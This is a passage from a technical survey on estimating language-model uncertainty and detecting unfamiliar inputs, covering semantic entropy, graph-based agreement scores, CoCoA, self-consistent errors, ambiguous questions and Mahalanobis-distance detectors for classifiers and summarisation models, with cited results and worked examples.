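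Farquhar and colleagues tested six newer models, from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, on five question sets covering trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, web searches and arithmetic. Across the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for the entropy of the ungrouped sampled strings and 0.698 for P(True). The result was stable across model families and sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters.

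In these comparisons, Farquhar and colleagues did not test a strong competitor, the perplexity of the answer actually given, which takes much less computation. Their token-probability baseline measured the spread of all the sampled strings.

The discrete version did about as well as the full one. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) reports a similar comparison on the same five question sets, in which the AUROCs of the two versions never differed by more than 0.005. The method therefore works almost as well without token probabilities. Grouping raised the AUROC from 0.678 to 0.842 on biomedical questions, but only from 0.835 to 0.841 on arithmetic problems, perhaps because there are few ways to phrase a number.

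### Agreement scores that need only text

Two answers can be partly alike. A model asked which city Zeus was the patron god of might say "Olympia" in one sample and "Greece" in another. Semantic entropy requires putting these in either the same group or different ones. *Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) instead gives each pair of answers a similarity from 0 to 1, using the NLI model's probability of entailment averaged over both directions. It treats the answers as points in a graph, with the similarities as the strengths of the links.

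Their simplest score, Deg, is one minus the average similarity. For m answers with similarities wᵢⱼ,

Deg = 1 − (1/m²) Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ

Confidence in answer j = (1/m) Σᵢ wᵢⱼ

If answers with the same meaning have a similarity of 1 and answers with different meanings have a similarity of 0, the ten samples from the example give 49 matching pairs for Paris and 9 for Lyon, counting each answer's match with itself. Deg is then 1 − 58/100 = 0.42. The second formula gives each "Paris" answer a confidence of 0.7 and each "Lyon" answer 0.3. Semantic entropy cannot distinguish between the two answers in this way because it has one value for the whole question.

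EigV estimates the number of distinct meanings, without requiring it to be whole. Let W be the matrix of similarities and D the diagonal matrix of its row sums. The normalised graph Laplacian is

L = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2)

and with λₖ for its eigenvalues,

EigV = Σₖ max(0, 1 − λₖ)

L has one zero eigenvalue for each disconnected group of points, by a standard theorem. The ten samples form two such groups, and the other eight eigenvalues are 1, so EigV is 2. For two answers with similarity s, EigV is 2/(1 + s). This equals 1 if the answers mean the same thing, 2 if they are unrelated, and 1.33 if their similarity is 0.5, as it might be for "Olympia" and "Greece".

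Lin and colleagues tested these scores on four models, including GPT-3.5, with 20 samples per question. For a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model on TriviaQA, keeping only the half of the answers that were most reliable according to Deg raised accuracy from 62% to around 90%. Three samples were enough for a large gain. Accuracy averaged over all levels of rejection was 85.3% with Deg, 79.2% with semantic entropy and 87.0% with a perfect ordering. With LLaMA 2, semantic entropy did slightly better than Deg, at 94.0% against 93.1%.

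The similarity measure mattered more than the choice between Deg and EigV. One such measure treats two answers as similar if they do not contradict each other. A model was asked why the plague that struck Athens was so devastating, and its answers included "a large flock of birds", "because they were" and "Soldiers returning from battle". Few of these contradict one another, so the contradiction-based score indicated low uncertainty, while the entailment-based score correctly indicated high uncertainty.

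### Combining agreement with token probability

Agreement ignores how probable the model found the answer it gave, and perplexity ignores what else the model might have said. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, multiplied the two kinds of score:

CoCoA = u(y) · (1/M) Σᵢ (1 − similarity(y, yᵢ))

Here y is the answer under assessment, u(y) is an uncertainty score based on its token probabilities, and y₁ to y_M are the samples. In this example, u(y) is the negative log-probability of the whole answer. If "Paris" has a probability of 0.5 and three samples in ten disagree with it, the score is 0.69 × 0.3 = 0.21. If the model had answered "Lyon", with a probability of 0.1 and seven samples in ten disagreeing, the score would be 2.30 × 0.7 = 1.61.

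Vashurin and colleagues tested three base models on question answering, translation and summarisation. The table gives the PRR for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over the datasets for each task. The version of CoCoA shown uses perplexity for u(y).

| Score | Question answering | Translation | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.397 | 0.411 | 0.194 |
| Deg | 0.422 | 0.342 | 0.191 |
| EigV | 0.388 | 0.274 | 0.190 |
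| Perplexity | 0.532 | 0.563 | 0.458 |
| CoCoA | 0.571 | 0.617 | 0.450 |

Without extra samples, perplexity alone did better than all three agreement scores on every task. This is probably partly because perplexity describes the specific output being assessed, while the agreement scores describe the whole set of samples. Vashurin and colleagues found that comparing the samples with the chosen output worked better than comparing them with one another.

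The ranking of these methods is not settled. Ou and colleagues found Deg and EigV the best overall of 21 methods, while *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) found no consistent winner among 24 methods that use only text. A developer who can read token probabilities should at least compare any agreement score with perplexity before relying on repeated sampling.

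### Errors repeated in every sample

All these scores assume that a model is more often right when its answers agree. Xiao et al. (2025) found in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* that this often held across eight datasets covering question answering, summarisation and writing database queries. But a model that has learned a falsehood can repeat it every time. Farquhar and colleagues did not design their method to detect such errors. They designed it to detect confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, changing with the random seed.

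Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how often models repeat an error and tested whether existing scores can detect such errors. They called an error self-consistent if the model's most probable answer and 15 random samples were all wrong and all meant the same thing. On a set of science questions, larger Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones. The number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so they made up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

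Tan and colleagues built test sets in which the wrong answers were either all self-consistent or all inconsistent. Across four models and two question sets, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on the inconsistent errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on the self-consistent ones. The AUROC can fall below 0.5 because self-consistent errors have an entropy of about zero by definition, while some right answers vary between samples and so have higher entropy. P(True) did better than semantic entropy on the self-consistent errors, at 0.53 to 0.75, but still much worse than it did on the inconsistent ones.

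CoCoA also fails to detect an error that the model repeats in every sample, because its second factor is then zero, which makes the whole score zero however low the token probability. Taking more samples at the same temperature mostly produces more copies of the error. Tan and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5, so some of the errors they counted as self-consistent might have varied at a higher temperature.

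A second model may help detect self-consistent errors, because models often make different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues had a second model read the first model's answer and trained a probe on the second model's hidden states. Combining this probe with one on the original model raised the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B's self-consistent errors on the science questions from 0.792 to 0.866. This method requires labelled answers and access to both models' hidden states. *Uncovering Confident Failures* proposes comparing only the answers, adding a term for how much less similar answers from different models are than answers from a single model. Neither method can detect a mistake that all the models share.

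### Mistakes in grouping and long answers

Semantic entropy also depends on the NLI model's judgements. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 by hand and found that 92.7% were correct on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA. Even a correct judgement may group answers in a way that doesn't suit the user's purpose. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, LLaMA 2 sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year, but the year doesn't entail the full date, so the program put them in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer. If one of three samples gives only the year and the other two give the full date, the discrete entropy is 0.64, but it would be 0 if all three were in one group. Most people asking that question would accept either answer, but someone filling in a legal form might need the full date.

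Entailment judgements can also be inconsistent. The model may label A and B as matching, and B and C as matching, but not A and C. Because the program compares a new answer with only one member of each group, these inconsistencies can make the groups depend on the order of the samples. Deg and EigV avoid this problem because they use all the pairwise similarities instead of grouping the answers.

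Two long answers to the same prompt may agree on some claims, differ on others, and cover different topics. One sampled biography might describe a person's family and another their career, and comparing the two as wholes would treat this variation as uncertainty about the facts. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split each biography into separate claims and had a language model write questions that each claim would answer. They sampled three new answers to each question, computed the discrete entropy of those answers together with the original claim, and averaged it over the questions.

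On 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than an adapted form of P(True) or asking the model whether the claim was likely to be true. P(True) gave slightly better accuracy on the remaining claims only once the system had rejected more than the most uncertain 20%. Semantic entropy requires many extra answers, however. A biography had about seven claims on average, so even one question per claim, with three answers to each question, would mean about 21 extra answers.

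### Questions with several valid answers

A model can also give varied answers because several of them are right. Tomov and colleagues prove that entropy is informative about epistemic uncertainty when there is only one right answer. High entropy means that no answer, including the right one, has a very high probability. With two possible answers and an entropy of 0.61, the right answer has a probability of at most 0.7, so the epistemic uncertainty is at least −log 0.7, or 0.36. Low entropy does not guarantee low epistemic uncertainty on a single question, because the model may be sure of a wrong answer, but a model that does well on average cannot make such errors often.

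Both arguments fail when a question has several right answers, because the model's distribution alone does not show how far it is from the true one. Tomov and colleagues measured the effect on two question sets they had built, MAQA∗ (468 questions) and AmbigQA∗ (2,553 questions). They built both from counts of how often facts occur together in English Wikipedia, using an entailment model to check that the text stated each fact. Counts from two other large text collections gave similar distributions.

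They tested base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B. For each score, they measured the probability that it correctly orders two questions by how far the model's distribution is from the true one. As with AUROC, 0.5 is chance. The table gives the range over the six models.

| Score | TriviaQA (one right answer) | MAQA∗ | AmbigQA∗ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
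| Sequence probability | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Linear probe on hidden states | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |

The scores performed worse as the true distribution became more even. On the most ambiguous questions, many wrongly indicated higher uncertainty where the model was closer to the truth. A method designed for such questions, which tests whether a response changes when the prompt contains other answers, scored only 0.53 to 0.60 on MAQA∗.

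This test measures how far a model's distribution over answers is from the true one, so the results do not show that semantic entropy fails to detect wrong answers on such questions. In the earlier question about one component of the fire triangle, the true distribution is spread almost evenly over heat, fuel and oxygen. A model that gives "heat" a probability of 0.98 and the other two 0.01 each has a divergence of 1.91, a large epistemic error by this measure, even though all its answers are correct. A user who wants one component has no reason to care whether the model names all three in proportion to their frequency on Wikipedia. Tomov and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has shown that models would approach those frequencies with unlimited data.

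In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) tested correctness directly and found a milder version of the problem. They found that six scores, including semantic entropy and CoCoA, predicted errors better on unambiguous questions than on ambiguous ones. They then trained a separate error predictor for each kind of question and weighted the predictors by the estimated probability that the question was ambiguous. Information about ambiguity raised the PRR of some scores by more than 0.10, and it helped even on TriviaQA, where about 16% of the questions are ambiguous.

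Ambiguous questions are hard to recognise. On AmbigQA, the question set from which Tomov and colleagues built theirs, semantic entropy distinguished ambiguous from unambiguous questions with an AUROC of only 0.54. Hidden states from the middle of the model reached 0.73, but on TriviaQA they did no better than semantic entropy, at 0.56.

*MAQA* (2024), which introduced the other original question set, reports a more favourable result. According to Staliūnaitė and colleagues, it found that entropy and agreement between responses remained useful on questions with several answers, while the largest logit and stated confidence became much less useful. But Tomov and colleagues point out that the study asked the model to list all the valid answers at once. The complete list is then the single right response, so variation between samples again suggests missing knowledge. Asking for the full list,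 where an application allows it, may therefore be a simple way to make agreement scores more informative.

### The cost of sampling

Sampling ten answers means generating about ten times as much text as sampling one. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that CoCoA may require too much computation where users need a fast reply. Comparing the answers takes less computation than generating them. Ten answers form 45 pairs, but fewer comparisons are needed if each new answer is checked against only one member of each group. If the seven Paris answers in the example come first, 11 comparisons are enough. Kuhn and colleagues note that each comparison takes much less time than generating one token with the main model.

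When answers are short, random sampling also wastes samples on duplicates, and the score changes from one run to the next. *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues, 2026) replaces random sampling with beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial answers at each step and extends them. This produces distinct, high-probability answers. Beam search requires control over how the model generates text, which many commercial interfaces do not offer.

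*Embedding Semantic Entropy* removes the entailment model and groups answers by the similarity of their embeddings, which reduces the work of comparing answers but not of generating them. Vashurin and colleagues trained a small model to predict the agreement score from the hidden states of a single answer. Developers can also train the language model itself to state the confidence that sampling would have given. These two training methods require sampling only during a single round of training, instead of for every question, but because they predict agreement, they will still miss an error that the model repeats every time.

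## Mahalanobis distance in text classifiers

People use feature distances mainly to find unfamiliar inputs, not wrong answers. The methods compare a model's hidden state for a new input with its hidden states for reference texts. Much of the early research on text used classifiers, which give each text one label from a fixed list. For example, a bank's chatbot might label each message with one of fifty intents, such as checking a balance or reporting a lost card, and act on that label. A request for a pizza recipe also gets one of the fifty labels, unless a detector rejects it first.

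### From class means to a distance

Kimin Lee and colleagues proposed Mahalanobis distance as a detector for image classifiers in 2018. In 2021, Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues tested it on text classifiers built from transformers, the type of network behind current language models (*Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*).

The program first runs every training text x through the classifier and saves one feature ψ(x), usually a vector from just before the output layer. (Some later methods measure a distance for every token instead.) It then averages the features in each class c, which contains N_c texts:

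μ_c = (1/N_c) Σ ψ(x), summed over the texts in class c

Next it subtracts the class mean from each feature and uses the differences from all N texts to estimate one covariance matrix S. This matrix records how much the features vary in each direction around their class means:

S = (1/N) Σ (ψ(x) − μ_c)(ψ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ, summed over all texts, where c is the class of x

The score of a new text is its squared distance to the nearest class mean:

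d²(x) = min_c (ψ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (ψ(x) − μ_c)

The inverse matrix S⁻¹ gives more weight to differences in directions where familiar texts vary little. Suppose features have two components, a single class has mean (0, 0), and the variances are 4 and 0.25 with no correlation. The squared distance of a point (a, b) is then a²/4 + b²/0.25, which is 9/4 = 2.25 for (3, 0) and 2.25/0.25 = 9 for (0, 1.5). The point (3, 0) is twice as far from the mean in ordinary distance, but it is 1.5 standard deviations away, while (0, 1.5) is 3 standard deviations away.

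The formula comes from a Gaussian model of the features. If the features in class c follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ_c and covariance S, and k is the number of components, then

log p(ψ(x) | c) = −½ d_c²(x) − ½ log det S − (k/2) log 2π

where d_c² is the squared distance to the mean of class c. The last two terms are the same for every text and every class, so the nearest class is also the one that makes the feature most likely, and ranking texts by distance gives the same order as ranking them by that likelihood. In the example, the density at (3, 0) is exp(½(9 − 2.25)), or about 29, times the density at (0, 1.5).

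Müller and Hein (2025) state in *Mahalanobis++* that this derivation assumes the features in each class are Gaussian and all classes share the same covariance. A single Gaussian fits badly when the data form several clusters, but *Rainproof* (2022) notes that text classification reduces this problem by treating each class separately. The covariance is shared partly because a class may have too few examples to estimate its own. One common intent dataset has 100 training texts per class, which is too few to determine how features vary in a space of several hundred dimensions.

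The method requires class labels for the reference texts but no examples of unfamiliar texts. Developers often set the distance threshold so that 95% of familiar texts fall below it.

### Class probability as a baseline

The usual baseline is the maximum softmax probability, which Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed for this purpose in 2016. The uncertainty score is

u(x) = 1 − max_c p(c | x)

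A confidence score based on class probabilities requires no stored means or covariance, unlike Mahalanobis distance. But the probabilities must sum to 1 over the known classes, so they measure only how likely each class is relative to the others.

Suppose the example has a second class, with its mean at (0, 2) and the same covariance. The point (0, 1.5) then has a squared distance of 1 from the second mean, so its score drops from 9 to 1. The point (3, 0) has squared distances of 2.25 and 18.25 from the two means. If the classes are equally common, the Gaussian model gives the first class a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−½ · 16)), or 0.9997. At (30, 0), the squared distances are 225 and 241. They still differ by 16, so the maximum softmax probability is still 0.9997, although the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest mean is 100 times larger.

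### Detecting unknown intents

Podolskiy and colleagues compared the two scores on three sets of requests to dialogue assistants. CLINC150 has 150 known intents and also includes requests that fit none of them. The unfamiliar texts in ROSTD are mostly vague, subjective or highly emotional. SNIPS has only seven intents, so the researchers held some out at random and treated those as unfamiliar. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model that encodes text as vectors, to classify the known intents. The table gives AUROCs averaged over ten runs.

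| Dataset | Maximum softmax probability | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 0.971 | 0.984 |
| ROSTD | 0.993 | 0.998 |
| SNIPS | 0.953 | 0.976 |

The difference on CLINC150 matters in practice, though it looks small. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar requests, softmax wrongly rejected 11.6% of ordinary requests and Mahalanobis distance wrongly rejected 6.8%. On the test set's 4,500 ordinary requests, that is about 520 wrong rejections compared with 310. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison in *Pseudo Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection using Pretrained Transformers* and found a similar gap, with AUROCs of 0.957 for softmax and 0.976 for Mahalanobis distance.

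The advantage of Mahalanobis distance depends on the features. With an older convolutional network on SNIPS, its AUROC was 0.871, compared with 0.937 for softmax.

Fine-tuning helped because it grouped the features into tight clusters. The output layer computes each class's logit as a weighted sum of the feature's components, so training can lower the loss by making features more similar within a class and more different between classes. In the fine-tuned RoBERTa, features on CLINC150 had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with their own class mean, where 1 means the same direction. The class means were almost perpendicular to one another and nearly equal in length.

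Since 150 means span at most 150 dimensions, familiar texts varied very little in the remaining directions. Mahalanobis distance magnifies any departure in those directions. For example, if the variance in one direction is 0.01, a displacement of 0.5 adds 0.25/0.01 = 25 to the squared distance. Podolskiy and colleagues found that unfamiliar requests had large components in these directions in the fine-tuned RoBERTa, but not in the original RoBERTa or the convolutional network. Euclidean distance, which ignores the variances, did far worse. Measuring the distance to a single mean for all familiar texts worked about as well as using one mean per class, and worked better when there were fewer training texts.

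In most of the remaining errors, the request resembled a known intent. On CLINC150, the detector matched a request to read a friend's message to the intent for sending a text message, and a question about Jennifer Aniston's age to the intent for asking how old the assistant is. Some apparent errors were mistakes in the labels, such as a request for today's weather forecast marked as unfamiliar even though the dataset has a weather intent. On SNIPS, results dropped sharply when the random split made one of two related intents known and the other unfamiliar.

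### Changes of style and changes of class

Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, distinguish semantic shift from background shift. In a semantic shift, the features that determine the label change, usually because the text belongs to a new class. An unknown intent is one example, as when a flight-booking assistant receives a request for meal vouchers. In a background shift, the topic, style or source changes but the labels still apply, as when a classifier trained on movie reviews receives book reviews.

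They compared two detectors on 14 pairs of English datasets. One used the maximum softmax probability of a fine-tuned RoBERTa, and the other used the perplexity of the input under GPT-2, a small text-generating model they trained further on the reference texts. The table shows four of the pairs.

| Reference texts | Unfamiliar texts | Shift | AUROC, perplexity | AUROC, softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
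| Five news categories | 36 other news categories | Semantic | 0.602 | 0.789 |
| Four Wikipedia categories | Ten other categories | Semantic | 0.754 | 0.888 |
| Short movie reviews | Long movie reviews | Background | 0.979 | 0.662 |
| Short movie reviews | Business reviews | Background | 0.987 | 0.575 |

Softmax did better on both semantic shifts, and perplexity did better on 11 of the 12 background shifts. But softmax's poor result on the business reviews isn't necessarily a fault. The classifier labelled 94.4% of them correctly, compared with 93.8% of the movie reviews, so its high confidence was justified. A detector should flag these reviews if its purpose is to identify a change in the data's source, but not if its purpose is to catch errors.

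Natural datasets differ in many ways at once, so Arora and colleagues also changed one thing at a time. To create a background shift, they appended 25 to 200 words of unrelated text to movie reviews, using encyclopedia text for the reference set and online comments for the unfamiliar set. Perplexity detected the difference better as the added text got longer, while softmax responded much less. To create a semantic shift, they treated the 40 most common news categories as familiar, then moved them to the unfamiliar set ten at a time. Softmax was more sensitive than perplexity to this shift.

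A simulation gave the same pattern. The two classes differed only in their semantic components, so the best possible classifier gave the background components zero weight. Moving a point along those components therefore could not change the classifier's confidence, just as moving from (3, 0) to (30, 0) did not in the earlier example.

Perplexity also has weaknesses. When test designers added the phrase "and true is true" five times to sentences from a familiar dataset, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.196, far worse than chance, while softmax had 0.516. Repetition is easy for language models to predict, so the altered sentences had lower perplexity than the originals.

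### What fine-tuning keeps and discards

Chen, Yang and colleagues (*Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, 2023) tested feature distances, which Arora and colleagues had not, on four background shifts and four semantic shifts. They computed Mahalanobis distance from RoBERTa's features before and after fine-tuning. The table gives average AUROCs.

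| Score | Background shift | Semantic shift |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.655 | 0.778 |
| Perplexity | 0.743 | 0.610 |
| Mahalanobis, fine-tuned features | 0.723 | 0.885 |
| Mahalanobis, original features | 0.933 | 0.742 |

The choice of features therefore mattered more than the choice between distance and softmax. The effect was largest with short movie reviews as the reference set and long ones as the unfamiliar set. With the threshold set to accept 95% of the short reviews, the detector accepted 0.01% of the long reviews using the original features and 91% using the fine-tuned features.

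Length alone would separate the two sets of reviews, which average 19 and 230 tokens. But a classifier doesn't need length to judge whether a review is positive, and fine-tuning gradually removed such information from its features. Chen and colleagues trained probes on the features from successive points in fine-tuning to predict sentence length and whether two adjacent words had been swapped. The probes became less accurate as fine-tuning went on, and detection of the long reviews also got worse. Training methods designed to preserve the original features recovered only part of what was lost.

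In *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) tested Mahalanobis distance on RoBERTa features before fine-tuning. The AUROC was at least 0.990 on all eight pairs in which the familiar and unfamiliar texts came from different datasets. But when they split one news dataset into familiar and unfamiliar categories, the AUROC was 0.550, barely above chance. Fine-tuning raised it to 0.877.

Before fine-tuning, the mean feature vectors of different news categories were only about 3 degrees apart, so the whole dataset formed one cluster. This made texts from other sources easy to detect, but new categories of news were almost impossible to detect. After one round of fine-tuning, the means were about 89 degrees apart. New categories became easier to separate from the known ones, but texts from other sources tended to land between the category clusters.

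Developers rarely know in advance which shift a system will meet, so Chen and colleagues combined the two distances in a score called GNOME. They put the distances on the same scale by subtracting each one's average on familiar texts and dividing by its standard deviation, then averaged the two. When the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar texts, GNOME also accepted 37% of unfamiliar texts under background shift and 36% under semantic shift. The original features alone gave 30% and 71%, and the fine-tuned features gave 81% and 34%. GNOME was therefore slightly worse than the better set of features on each shift but much better than the other set. It requires running the original model as well as the fine-tuned one.

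Kim and colleagues instead changed the training, teaching the classifier to keep artificial unfamiliar texts apart from the known classes. They made these texts by masking the words the classifier attended to most, one after another, until a text's Mahalanobis distance exceeded that of the familiar training texts. In a test of telling movie reviews from business reviews, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose from 0.646 to 0.928. Most of the gain came from a training objective that pulls each class together and pushes different classes apart, which reached 0.902 without the artificial texts. On CLINC150 the full method made almost no difference, at 0.977 against 0.976.

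### Whether distance answers the right question

Li and colleagues object that neither feature distances nor class probabilities directly measure unfamiliarity, and their objection applies to Mahalanobis distance too. In their test, a network classified airplanes, cats and trucks with about 95% accuracy, but Mahalanobis distance barely detected dogs, with an AUROC of 0.537. The network did not need features that tell cats from dogs to tell cats from vehicles, so no better distance formula could have fixed the problem.

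Even when the features contain the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, many irrelevant directions can make it hard to detect. Suppose familiar features are Gaussian with 100 independent components, and unfamiliar ones differ only by a shift of 3 standard deviations in one component. A detector that used only that component would have an AUROC of 0.97. The full squared distance averages 100 for familiar inputs, with a standard deviation of about 14, and the shift adds only 9 to the average, so the AUROC drops to about 0.67.

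Li and colleagues measured this effect in four image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. They found the main directions of variation across familiar and unfamiliar images, then kept whichever 32, 64, 128 or 256 gave the best detection. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. This selection isn't possible in practice, because it requires examples of the unfamiliar images in advance. Directions chosen for one unfamiliar dataset also made detection worse on others. Relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the distance to a broader cloud of data, improved detection little for the vision transformers, the stronger of the models tested.

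The objection also applies to perplexity. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input x comes from another distribution depends on the ratio p(x | other) / p(x), and perplexity estimates only p(x). For example, GPT-2 assigned low perplexity to the sentences ending in "and true is true", but they would be far more common in a collection of altered sentences than in the original dataset.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from images. The one language experiment used a BART model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tested only scores based on its logits and class probabilities. At a threshold that 95% of familiar sentence pairs passed, about 95% of the pairs from an image-caption dataset also passed, as did 83% to 88% of those from a question-answering dataset.

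The text experiments support a narrower version of the objection. The AUROC of 0.550 on new categories of news is close to the result for dogs and probably has the same cause. But the near-perfect results on texts from other datasets show that distance works well when the features capture the relevant difference. Language models also learn their original features by predicting text, which requires information about style and topic that a classifier might not need. But broad pretraining does not entirely remove the problem. Li and colleagues took features from a very large image model trained without labels and fitted a linear classifier to examples of familiar and unfamiliar images. On a hard test, even this classifier fell more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect AUROC, because the features did not fully separate the two groups. A developer should therefore test a distance on the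 kinds of unfamiliar text the system is likely to receive before relying on it.

### Normalising the features

Later work has tried to improve the distance instead of replacing it. Müller and Hein found that the Gaussian assumptions fail badly in many image models. In a high-dimensional Gaussian, nearly all feature vectors in a class should have about the same length, but the lengths varied widely within and between classes. Short feature vectors tended to get small distances whether or not the image resembled the training data, so the detector often accepted plain images, such as a solid block of colour.

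Their remedy is to divide each feature by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the distance:

ψ̂(x) = ψ(x) / ‖ψ(x)‖

For example, (3, 4) has a length of 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8), which keeps only its direction. Across 44 image models, this normalization reduced the average share of unfamiliar images accepted from 42.5% to 34.9%, with 95% of familiar images accepted. It helped all but three models, and in two of those three the feature lengths were already close to what a Gaussian would produce.

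Müller and Hein attribute the gain to a better Gaussian fit, but a better fit does not always improve detection. Li and colleagues gradually replaced the estimated covariance of an image model's features with the identity matrix, which treats all directions equally. The fit to familiar images got worse, but detection improved. Podolskiy and colleagues found the opposite on text, where Euclidean distance did much worse than Mahalanobis distance. Weighting by variance seems to help when the directions in which familiar inputs vary least are also the ones that distinguish them from unfamiliar inputs.

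Other recent methods for images adjust the normalisation or use more of the distances. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) tunes the amount of length correction using only familiar images, which beat fixed normalisation in most settings. *MahaVar* (2026) uses the distances to all the classes, because a familiar image tends to be close to one class and much farther from the rest. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) also normalises the features, but reports that adding a training penalty to pull each class towards its centre makes detection worse. Tight clusters helped with unknown intents, so this result too may not carry over from images to text.

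None of these corrections can restore information that the features lack. Some indirect evidence suggests that normalisation could help with text. On the divided news dataset, Uppaal and colleagues also measured the distance from each text to its near neighbours, using length-normalised features from the original RoBERTa. This gave an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.550 for Mahalanobis distance on unnormalised features. The two methods differ in both normalisation and type of distance, so the experiment does not show which change raised the score.

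## Feature distance in summarisation and translation

A summarisation or translation model does not sort its inputs into classes, so it has no class means to measure distance from. But it generates text, so the hidden states of both its input and its output can be compared with those of familiar text. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, therefore measured one distance for the input and another for the output. They tested whether these distances detect unfamiliar inputs and whether they predict output quality.

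### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Their models have an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the output. For an input of L tokens with final encoder states h₁, …, h_L, and an output of T tokens with final decoder states g₁, …, g_T, the features are plain averages:

z_in = (1/L) Σ hᵢ

z_out = (1/T) Σ gₜ

Ren and colleagues fitted one Gaussian to the input features of the training texts and another to the features of the human-written outputs. Each Gaussian has a single mean, so the formula for the squared distance d² is the same as for a classifier with one class.

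They then subtracted a second distance, measured from a background Gaussian fitted to a broad collection of text:

Relative distance = d²(z; training texts) − d²(z; background texts)

A negative score means that a text is closer to the training texts than to general text, after accounting for how much each collection varies. Suppose two articles both have a squared distance of 120 from the training texts, but their background distances are 150 and 90. Their plain distances are the same, but their relative distances are −30 and +30.

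The background texts came from large web crawls. For the output background, Ren and colleagues used what the model wrote when given those texts. These outputs require no human-written summaries and include the kinds of faults the model makes on unfamiliar inputs.

*A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) had introduced the relative distance for classifiers, fitting the background Gaussian to all the training data regardless of class. In one test on images, familiar and unfamiliar inputs differed clearly only in the 120 directions with the most variance. The remaining directions added similar amounts to both groups' distances, which obscured the difference. Subtracting the background distance cancelled most of those amounts and raised the AUROC from 0.750 to 0.811.

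The earlier example with 100 independent components shows the same effect. Unfamiliar features differed from familiar ones by 3 standard deviations in one component, and the plain distance had an AUROC of about 0.67. If a background Gaussian has ten times the familiar Gaussian's variance in that component but matches it in the other 99, those 99 terms cancel exactly. The relative distance is then 0.9 times the square of the remaining component, and the AUROC rises to 0.97.

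Subtracting the background distance also partly addresses the objection that a detector should compare two distributions instead of measuring only one. If both Gaussians fit, the relative distance equals 2 log(p_background(z) / p_training(z)) plus a constant. General text stands in for the unfamiliar source, which nobody knows in advance.

The benefit of the relative distance depends on how many irrelevant directions the features contain. On the CLINC150 intent dataset, it raised the AUROC from 0.755 to 0.920 with a BERT model that had not been fine-tuned. After fine-tuning, the plain distance reached 0.979 and the relative distance 0.976.

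### Detecting unfamiliar articles

For the summarisation experiment, Ren and colleagues used PEGASUS fine-tuned on XSum, a set of BBC articles with short summaries. They fitted the Gaussians to 10,000 XSum examples and 10,000 web pages. CNN/Daily Mail and Newsroom, which contain news from other publishers, served as near-OOD data. Reddit stories and the casual dialogues in SAMSum were far-OOD. The table gives AUROCs for distinguishing each OOD set from unseen BBC articles.

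| Score | CNN/Daily Mail | Newsroom | Reddit | SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the output | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.851 |
| Input, plain distance | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.995 |
| Input, relative distance | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Output, plain distance | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.985 | 0.985 |
| Output, relative distance | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Output, trained classifier | 0.989 | 0.982 | 1.000 | 0.997 |

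Perplexity did worse than chance on CNN/Daily Mail, because the model's summaries of those articles tended to have lower perplexity than its summaries of BBC articles. Averaging perplexity over ten runs with dropout raised the AUROC only to 0.497.

Some of those summaries were useless. Given an article about a man who fled the police by jumping into a creek in Kansas City, the model wrote "All images are copyrighted", which human raters gave the lowest possible score. Ren and colleagues suggest that output distance worked better than input distance for summaries because bad summaries, such as those with repeated or irrelevant text, look very different from human-written ones.

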